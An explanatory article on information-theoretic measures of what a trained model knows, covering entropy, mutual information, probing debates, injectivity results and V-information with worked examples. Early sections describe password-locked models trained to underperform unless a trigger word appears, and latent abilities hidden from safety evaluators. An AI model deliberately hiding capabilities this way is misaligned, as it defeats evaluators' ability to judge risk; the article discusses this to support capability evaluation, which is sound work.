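# Can usable-information measures quantify what a trained model knows?

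## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Usable-information measures use information theory to express, in bits, how much a trained machine-learning model helps someone predict something. Most work on these measures concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Researchers usually find out what such a model knows by giving it a test and counting the right answers. Measuring usable information is another way, but researchers disagree about which bits to count and whether the result should be called knowledge.

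Two models can get the same test score even when only one has learned the material. Suppose each answers 25 of 100 four-option questions about toxins correctly, the score expected from guessing. One was never trained on the relevant chemistry. The other learned it, but its developers then trained it to answer badly unless a certain word appears in the question. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced language models of the second kind, which show some of their abilities only when a password is present and otherwise imitate a much weaker model.

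An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether an ability the model doesn't show is latent or absent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data and computation, while teaching an absent one takes a larger and more predictable amount of information. Abilities can be latent even when nobody has deliberately locked them. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly drawn unsuspected abilities out of ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

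### Models, representations and probes

A language model consists of a fixed set of calculations and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same whatever input, or prompt, a user gives the model. Each layer of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called internal activations. Each list is a representation of the input, so it changes with the prompt. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

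Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on additional data, which changes its weights. Prompting changes only the model's input. Both can elicit an ability, which means bringing out something the model could already do. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something it couldn't do before.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmark accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It depends only on the model's outputs, so an evaluator can measure it without examining the model's internals.

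Researchers who want to look inside a model often use a probe, a small predictor trained to read some property off the model's representations. To probe for parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves each word's representation, and pairs it with the correct label (noun, verb and so on). A classifier then learns to predict the label from the representation while the model stays frozen, and the researcher tests the classifier on words left out of its training. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* uses the term probe family for the set of classifiers the researcher is willing to choose from, such as all linear ones. Choosing the family amounts to choosing an observer, because it determines which ways of reading the representations are allowed.

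Hewitt illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A box receives hard logic puzzles. Solving each one means setting many variables to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. For each variable, the box outputs a made-up word, either "blep" or "fren". When the box was new, a coin toss that nobody saw decided which word means "true". The output looks like gibberish until an observer tries both translations and finds that one of them solves the puzzles. This translation is a very small probe. A second box outputs only a serial number unique to each puzzle, and no simple translation of it helps.

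### Counting in bits

Information theory measures the information in an outcome by how surprising it is. If a predictor gives an outcome probability $p$, the outcome carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 carries 2, one with probability 1/8 carries 3, and a certain outcome carries none. A bit here is an amount of information, not a binary digit, the 0 or 1 that a computer stores. The tutorial *Information Theory* (2018) compares confusing the two to mistaking a pint bottle for a pint of milk. A binary digit carries at most one bit on average, and may carry much less.

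The cost in bits is also a code length. Suppose a weather station reports one of four conditions each day, with these probabilities, and wants to send its reports in as few binary digits as it can:

| Report | Probability | Code word | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

Common reports get short code words and rare ones get long ones. The average is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits a day, and no code can do better over the long run. That floor is the entropy of the reports:

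$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. The fraction is an average over many tosses. A code for a long run of tosses can have an expected length within one bit of the run's total entropy, which works out to about 0.47 binary digits per toss.

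Now let the station use the wrong probabilities. If it treats the four conditions as equally likely, every report costs 2 bits, a quarter of a bit more than necessary. If it swaps the probabilities of sun and snow, the average rises to 2.5 bits, worse than not knowing the climate at all. The average cost of encoding what really happens, with a code built on some predictor's probabilities $q$, is that predictor's cross-entropy:

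$$H(p,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{q(y)}.$$

It equals the entropy when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right and exceeds it otherwise. Training a language model reduces this quantity, which many papers call the log loss. Some report it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Voita and Titov (2020) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that learning to predict labels and learning to compress them are the same task.

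A small artificial language shows how the two quantities can form a scale for measuring knowledge. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on strings in which categories of tokens follow a fixed order, with ten equally probable tokens in each required category. A model that has learned the order perfectly still needs $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, for each of those tokens, because nothing in the string indicates which of the ten will come. A model that has learned nothing needs more. The study counts the bits a model needs for a fixed set of strings at successive points in training and compares them with these two extremes. The experimenters can calculate the language's entropy because they designed it, whereas the exact entropy of ordinary English is unknown.

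Mutual information concerns two variables at once. It is the number of bits that knowing one of them saves in predicting the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty left in $Y$ once $X$ is known. Say that half of a set of film reviews are positive, so that each verdict carries 1 bit. Say also that a positive review contains the word "great" nine times in ten and a negative one only one time in ten. A reader who checks for the word has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Had the word been equally common in both groups it would be zero.

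An actual predictor can save at most this much on average. Consider one that looks for "great" and is right about 90% of reviews. If it gives its chosen label a probability of only 0.6, it needs 0.80 bits per review and so saves 0.20. If it gives that label a probability of 0.999, it saves almost nothing, because each label it gets wrong takes about ten bits to encode. Voita and Titov state the general rule that mutual information is an upper limit on how far any predictor can compress the labels on average.

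The definition of mutual information puts no limit on the computation needed to achieve the reduction in uncertainty. In Hewitt's serial-number box example, the number identifies the puzzle, and the puzzle determines whether a solution exists, so the mutual information between the number and the answer is as large as it can be. An observer would still have to look up the puzzle and solve it to get the answer.

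### Three things that "what the model knows" can mean

People use the phrase "what a trained model knows" for at least three different things, and a measure built for one may give no information about the others.

What a model knows can mean what its representations carry about the current input. A prompt might give a locker code near the top and ask for it many lines later. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) analyzes such cases using two mutual informations: the available information, between the true value and the model's internal state, and the used information, between the true value and the model's answer. If the code is one of four equally likely values and the internal state determines it, 2 bits are available. If the answers carry only half a bit about the code, the model has used a quarter of the available information. The ratio of used to available information can't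 exceed one, because the answer depends on the true value only through the internal state. Probes and the information measures built on them address this sense of knowing.

What a model knows can also mean what its weights store about the world. A model can complete a sentence about the capital of France without a prompt that mentions Paris, because it learned the fact in training. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a computable definition of this knowledge. For a given question, the model's score is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer in which it ranks the correct answer higher. The ranking can use the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which measures its external knowledge, or its internal activations, which measures its internal knowledge.

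They compared the two on about 1,700 questions, using three open-weight models with seven to nine billion weights each. They trained a linear probe on other questions to produce the internal ranking. In 9% of cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The border between stored facts and current representations is not sharp, since the researchers accessed the stored fact by giving the model a question with a candidate answer and reading the resulting activations. Measures based on how well a model compresses text instead use its output probabilities to assess stored knowledge.

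Finally, the phrase can mean what the model can do after a little more training or a better prompt. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Because so few parameters changed, the pretrained model plausibly already had most of what the task required. Donoway and colleagues address this sense with excess description length, which is roughly the number of bits of generalizable information that a model takes in from its training examples. They say it describes compression by a particular training procedure, not information at the level of meaning or representations.

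A model can easily know something in one of these three senses but not another. After reading a confidential memo, a model has representations that contain facts missing from its weights. A model whose weights contain a fact may not represent it while working on an unrelated prompt. A model may also lack a skill in every present sense yet learn it from a modest number of examples. In that case, an evaluator can use its performance after training to judge how hard the skill was to acquire, but can infer little about what the model knew before training.

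### Where the answer matters, and the views on offer

Probing and capability elicitation both depend on these measures. Researchers use probing to learn which properties of language or the world a network's representations encode. In capability elicitation, an evaluator tries to find the most a model can do, and needs to distinguish a hidden ability from one that the elicitation itself has taught. *Bits That Count* proposes excess description length for making this distinction, based on the finding that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance.

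The highest-stakes use of these measures is testing models for dangerous knowledge. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a code for developers of general-purpose AI, requires signatories to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. This includes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. The code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at eliciting a model's abilities as the relevant misusers would be, so a low score from a casual test does not meet the standard. It is hard to say whether a measurement in bits could meet it, because the measurement would have to provide evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

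Five views compete over what to measure:

- Only total information matters, so the right quantity is the mutual information between a representation and a property, however much work it takes to extract.
- Information counts only if a limited observer can use it, since, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a representation can hold a great deal about a property in a form that a linear predictor cannot exploit.
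- Knowledge shows in how short a description becomes, once the description includes the cost of the predictor or of the examples needed to train it.
- Compression of text measures both a model's general ability and the quantity of facts it has stored.
- Performance on tasks is what counts, and a number of bits is of interest only as far as it predicts what the model will do.

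## The view that only total information matters

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest case for using mutual information, with no limit on the observer. Researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about something, such as each word's part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally, so they treat a probe as a tool for estimating mutual information and judge it by how accurate its estimate is.

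### Why a bigger probe gives a better estimate

Let $Y$ be the property and $R$ the representation. The quantity to estimate is $I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$. Nobody can compute the last term directly, because that would take the true probability of every label given every representation. A researcher can instead measure the cross-entropy of a probe, with probabilities $q$, on new examples. Its excess over the true figure is the KL divergence:

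$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

This excess can't be negative, so

$$I(Y;R) \;\geq\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

Apart from sampling error, every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information a representation holds about the labels. Suppose the labels carry 3.6 bits each, and a linear probe needs 0.5 bits to encode a label while a large neural network needs 0.3. The linear probe's bound is 3.1 bits and the network's is 3.3. Choosing the linear probe because it is simpler gives a worse estimate of the same quantity. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can get, however large it is.

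They followed their own advice on BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector reflecting the whole sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits using BERT's vectors, and to 0.39 bits using vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. Context therefore added about 0.16 bits, and most of the information about a word's part of speech was in the word itself.

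### Control tasks and selectivity

The advice to use the biggest probe contradicts *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself, so that its accuracy would reveal little about the representation. To test for this, they invented control tasks. For part of speech, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

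Hewitt and Liang ran several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier model that also computes word vectors from context:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only a tenth of a point on real tags, but it is far better at memorising meaningless ones. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut.

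The two sides disagree about what a probe is for. Hewitt and Liang compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. They want a probe with little skill of its own, so that its success reflects the representation. Pimentel and colleagues hold that the amount of information in a representation doesn't depend on the probe, and that a weak probe underestimates it. They see no difference between a probe learning a task from a representation and the representation encoding what the task requires.

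Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They reply that the linear probe's results on ELMo's layers show only that the information is more accessible in one layer, not that the other lacks it.

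Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang by rearranging the equation above:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well. This argument supports their position only when representations are being compared. The KL term in the loss can't fall below zero, so a loss of 0.2 bits on labels with 3.6 bits of entropy proves that the representation holds at least 3.4 bits of information about them, however powerful the probe is. But if one layer gives a loss of 0.2 and another 0.3, the difference may come entirely from how well the two probes fit. So Pimentel and colleagues are right about single scores, and Hewitt and Liang have good reason to distrust comparisons like the one between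 ELMo's layers.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with the baseline that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which keeps the real labels but replaces the representation with a context-free one. In theory the two methods have almost the same error, but over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was only 0.16 in English and 0.09 in French, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as strong agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one method gives similarly low correlations. Even so, the two methods rank probes quite differently.

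*Probing via Prompting* (2022) revealed a further weakness of control tasks. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that a representation can help with random tags too, so accuracy on them doesn't depend only on the probe. Researchers still find the idea of control tasks useful, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted it to check that probes on two models, with seven and eight billion weights, were detecting more than a state's position in a chain of reasoning.

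### Why the representation holds no more than the sentence

The case for mutual information has a consequence that its own proponents find awkward. It follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that no function can increase the information a variable carries about something else:

$$I(Y; f(X)) \;\leq\; I(Y; X).$$

The reason is simple. Anyone who has $X$ can compute $f(X)$, so having $X$ can't be worse, provided that computation is free.

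Now let $S$ be a sentence and $R$ the representation that a model computes from it.

1. $R$ is a function of $S$, so $I(Y;R) \leq I(Y;S)$. The model can't add information about grammar to the sentence.
2. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same representation. Then some function $g$ turns each representation back into its sentence, so that $g(R) = S$.
3. Apply the inequality to $g$. This gives $I(Y;S) = I(Y;g(R)) \leq I(Y;R)$.
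4. Each quantity is at most as large as the other, so they are equal: $I(Y;R) = I(Y;S)$.

The representation holds exactly as much information about part of speech, sentiment, authorship or any other property as the raw text does. If someone encrypts a sentence in a way that allows perfect decryption, the scrambled text also has the same mutual information with every property of the original, but nobody would say that the cipher knows grammar.

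### Evidence that language models are invertible

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two sentences share a representation. They thought the assumption mild, since there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. For decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current chatbots, there is now a proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, show that such a model almost certainly gives different prompts different final vectors. (A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective.)

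In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues consider how the distance between a model's vectors for two prompts varies with its weights. This distance changes so smoothly that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of being in it. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that ordinary training can't move randomly chosen weights into the thin set.

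They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that gave the same vector in any model they tested. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt tries one token after another at each position until the resulting vector matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, it recovered all 100 prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vectors from every position. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work.

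The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families and found no two prompts with the same representation, either at full precision or with each activation rounded to eight binary digits. Rounding to four digits produced a few matches. A few matches among many thousands of prompts would barely lower the mutual information, so rounding gives no reason to think that a model's representations differ much in how many bits they hold.

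*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are almost certainly injective before any training. A network with random weights therefore has as much mutual information with the grammar of a sentence as a fully trained one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends injectivity to a model's next-token probabilities, so these contain as much information about the prompt as the internal vectors do. Total information can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, which is a serious defect in a measure of what training has achieved.

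### When nobody can measure it, and when there is nothing to measure

Mutual information is also hard to estimate from data. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method gives a reliable lower bound for every possible distribution, the bound it gives from $N$ samples will almost never exceed $2 \ln N + 5$ nats, or about 47 bits for a million samples. This is because rare events can change the true value a great deal without appearing in the data. An event with probability $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples.

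This ceiling matters when measuring how much of a long document a representation preserves, which may be hundreds of bits. It matters much less for part of speech, since a choice among 45 tags carries at most 5.5 bits. The problem there is the unknown KL term. In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, BERT's vectors appeared to hold no more information about part of speech than fastText's, and in Turkish they appeared to hold 0.13 bits less. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT than for fastText if BERT's vectors identify the word, because anyone who knows the word can look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to probes that had too little training data.

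Better estimators have helped in some cases. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) reports reliable results on artificial data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, but only where a few underlying variables accounted for the dependence. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that no estimator was best in all settings, and that in some, modern neural methods did little better than simple ones.

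A more basic limit is that mutual information can't show whether a particular trained model has stored a particular fact. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out, the data-processing inequality is a theorem about random variables with a specified joint distribution. Neither a finished set of weights nor the fact that Paris is the capital of France is a random variable. Something that can take only one value has no entropy, so the mutual information between these weights and this fact is zero whether or not the model can name the capital.

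Mutual information gives a useful number only if someone specifies what could have been different. Probing does this by sampling sentences, so mutual information suits questions about what a representation retains from the current prompt. For stored facts, an experimenter could invent people, give each a random birthplace and train a model on the list, so that both facts and weights vary from one run to the next. The facts a model learns from ordinary text come with no such distribution. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, avoid the problem by measuring the length of computer programs, which makes sense for a single set of weights.

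### What is left for a probe to measure

Someone who accepts all this can conclude that probing isn't well founded. The result of a perfect probe would be known in advance, since the representation and the sentence must contain the same amount of information about grammar. Comparing the representation with context-free vectors would still be informative, but it would measure how much context matters for grammar in English or Turkish, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

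The alternative is to say that probes measure how easy information is to extract. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* gives an example in which this varies while the total stays fixed. A learner searches $n$ positions and may inspect only some of them. If it inspects none, it learns nothing, but if it inspects them all, it learns $\log_2 n$ bits from the same data, or 10 bits for 1,024 positions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) applies a similar limit to invertibility, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

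Most researchers have taken this second course, including those who made the argument for total information. Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging the field to study ease of extraction instead of probe size or amount of information. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later called the conclusion of the total-information argument unintuitive and traced it to the assumption that the observer already knows the true probabilities. They proposed a Bayesian version of mutual information that depends on how much data the observer has seen. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise studies how a model organises and uses the information in its input, and disclaims any search for information that the input lacks.

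Ease of extraction needs a definition, though. Counting a probe's layers doesn't measure it, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues knew of no rigorous attempt to define it, except possibly V-information, which limits the observer to a chosen set of predictors.

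## The view that information counts only if a limited observer can use it

Many probing studies now use a definition of ease that borrows an idea from cryptography. Almost no cipher is safe from an opponent with unlimited computing power, so cryptographers study opponents with limited resources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made the same change to information theory in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They restrict the observer to a chosen set of predictors, V, and count only the bits those predictors can save. They call the result V-information.

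### The definition

A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, or a blank input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible answer. The predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ contains all the predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. The conditional V-entropy is the average number of bits that the best of them needs to encode the answer after seeing $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right].$$

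The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value that the predictors reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-entropy, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$, is the same quantity when the predictors get only the blank input. V-information is the difference between the two:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)}_{\text{bits needed without } X} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{bits needed with } X}.$$

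The family must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, which means the observer can always ignore its input. If any predictor in the family can output some set of probabilities, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs those probabilities whatever the input.

Without this condition, seeing the input could make predictions worse. In the film review example, half the reviews are positive, and the word "great" points to the right verdict nine times in ten. If an observer who reads the reviews has only one predictor, which gives the verdict suggested by the word a probability of 0.9999, each mistake adds a loss of over 13 bits, and the average loss is 1.33 bits per review. Someone who read nothing and gave even odds would have a loss of only 1 bit, so the V-information would be −0.33 bits. Optional ignorance rules this out, because the observer could give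 even odds too. V-information is therefore never negative, and it is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Most neural networks satisfy the condition as long as training can set the weights on the input to zero.

Some familiar quantities are special cases of V-information. If the family contains every possible predictor, the best one gives the true probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also consider a much smaller family, in which $Y$ is a number and every predictor outputs a bell curve of fixed width whose centre depends linearly on $X$. They show that V-information is then the variance of $Y$ multiplied by $R^2$, the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. Measuring $Y$ in centimetres instead of metres therefore makes V-information 10,000 times larger, whereas mutual information doesn't depend on units. This problem doesn't arise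 when the answers come from a fixed list, such as parts of speech.

Enlarging the family of predictors can lower either entropy but cannot raise it, so their difference could in principle rise or fall. In classification, though, even simple predictors can usually learn how common each label is. Enlarging the family then leaves $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ unchanged, so V-information cannot fall.

### How computation creates usable information

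Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate the main difference from mutual information. Let $X$ be a set of messages encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, let $Y$ be some label on each message, and let the family consist of programs that classify ordinary text. These programs can predict almost nothing about the label from the encrypted messages, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$ is close to zero. If $t$ is the decryption procedure, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ is well above zero. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, although it leaves their mutual information with the label unchanged.

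Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Data Checklist*, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about terminology, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and V-information is a different quantity.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very hard, so an observer limited to fast algorithms could predict the product from the primes but not the reverse.

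Xu and colleagues tested the idea on short videos of moving digits. In one version the digits moved completely predictably, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. With an image-predicting neural network as the observer, V-information generally fell, though irregularly, as the frames got further apart. An algorithm that used these values could put frames back in order when they were fewer than nine steps apart.

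### A worked example

A small example shows all of this in numbers. Let $A$ and $B$ be two fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ | $A \times B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

$Y$ equals 1 with probability 1/2, so its entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who knows both tosses knows $Y$ for certain, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

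Now let the observer use only logistic predictors, the standard linear method for yes-or-no questions. Such a predictor computes a score $s = w_0 + w_1 A + w_2 B$ and gives $Y = 1$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. To predict $Y$ correctly, the score must be negative when the tosses match and positive when they differ. But the two scores for matching tosses add up to $2w_0 + w_1 + w_2$, and so do the two scores for differing tosses, so both pairs have the same average score, $m$.

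It follows that no choice of weights beats guessing:

1. With a score of $s$, encoding the answer 0 costs $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ bits and encoding the answer 1 costs $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ bits.
2. Both of these curves bend upwards, so the average cost over a pair is at least the cost at the pair's average score, $m$.
3. The overall average is therefore at least $\tfrac12\left[\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \log_2(1+e^{-m})\right] = \tfrac12\log_2(2 + e^{m} + e^{-m})$.
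4. The sum $e^{m} + e^{-m}$ is never less than 2, so the average cost is never less than $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit.

The observer needs 1 bit with the input and 1 bit without it, so the V-information is zero.

If the same observer also receives the product $A \times B$ as an input, it can use the score $s = c\,(-1 + 2A + 2B - 4AB)$, which equals $-c$ when the tosses match and $+c$ when they differ. The log loss on each answer is then $\log_2(1+e^{-c})$ bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. The reduction is 0.55 bits at $c = 1$, 0.93 at $c = 3$ and 0.99 at $c = 5$, and it approaches 1 bit as $c$ grows. No single predictor achieves the full reduction, but V-information is defined by the limit, so it is exactly 1 bit.

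The product doesn't increase the mutual information, but it gives the logistic observer a value that it can't compute from $A$ and $B$ itself. A more capable observer, such as a small neural network, would get the full bit from $A$ and $B$ alone. A layer in a trained network can similarly compute features that a linear probe can't, which is why V-information can distinguish a trained network's representations from an untrained network's when mutual information can't.

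### Estimating it from data

Xu and colleagues prove that a sample can give a reliable estimate of V-information if the family is simple enough. Let $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the value calculated from $N$ examples. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\left| I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}} \right| \;\leq\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise in $N$ examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The constant $B$ bounds the absolute value of every log-probability.

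The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, that no predictor gives a true answer a probability below a fixed floor, and that the researcher has found the best predictor for the sample. Because the weights of the logistic predictors above can grow without limit, a researcher would have to cap them to meet the second assumption.

The guarantee is also loose at ordinary sample sizes. If no probability may fall below about 0.7%, $B$ is 5 nats. For 95% confidence, the last term alone is then 0.39 bits with 10,000 examples and 0.04 bits with a million. Many differences reported in probing studies are smaller than that. Actual errors are usually well below such a worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are. Even so, the guarantee is stronger than any possible for mutual information, because McAllester and Stratos showed that no method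 can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information without an enormous sample.

With large neural networks, researchers train a predictor and measure its loss on new examples. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to find the best predictor, so they have to assume that it does.

### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average over a whole distribution. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, broke it down into a score for each example, called pointwise V-information or PVI:

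$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

Here $g'$ is the best predictor in the family that is given the input, and $g$ is the best one that isn't. To estimate PVI, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on inputs with their labels and another on the labels alone, then compares the probabilities the two copies assign to the correct label of a new example. The average PVI over the distribution is the V-information.

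A single PVI can be negative even though the average can't. Suppose the predictor of film reviews assigns probability 0.9 to the verdict suggested by "great". A typical review then scores $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits, but a negative review that contains the word scores $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The observer would have done better on that review without reading it. Weighting the two scores by how often they occur gives the average of 0.53 bits.

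Very low scores often point to errors in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one test pair, the first sentence describes a woman laughing and the second says she is not laughing, yet the pair is labeled as an implication. Its PVI was −7.9 bits for BERT. If the three labels are about equally common, BERT correctly gave this mistaken label a low probability, roughly 0.0014.

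Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared V-information with accuracy by fine-tuning four models on SNLI for ten passes through the training data. The models ranked in the same order on both measures. By the tenth pass, however, the estimates of V-information were at their lowest for every model, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. They explain that the models became less certain of correct labels long before they started choosing wrong ones. When the probability of the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the answer is still correct, but the log loss rises from 0.07 to 0.74 bits.

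This makes the bit-based estimate an earlier warning of overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples. The advantage comes from log loss, though, and anyone who tracks log loss gets it without V-information. Only the estimate of SNLI's V-information fell, not the V-information itself, which depends on the best predictor in the family. That predictor doesn't get worse when someone overtrains another one.

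Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that predictions started to go wrong at about the same PVI, near 0.5 bits, in three datasets. They take this as evidence that bits allow comparisons across datasets that accuracy doesn't. In SNLI, arithmetic explains much of this threshold. A model always answers correctly when it gives the right label more than half the probability, and with three equally common labels, that corresponds to a PVI above $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58 bits.

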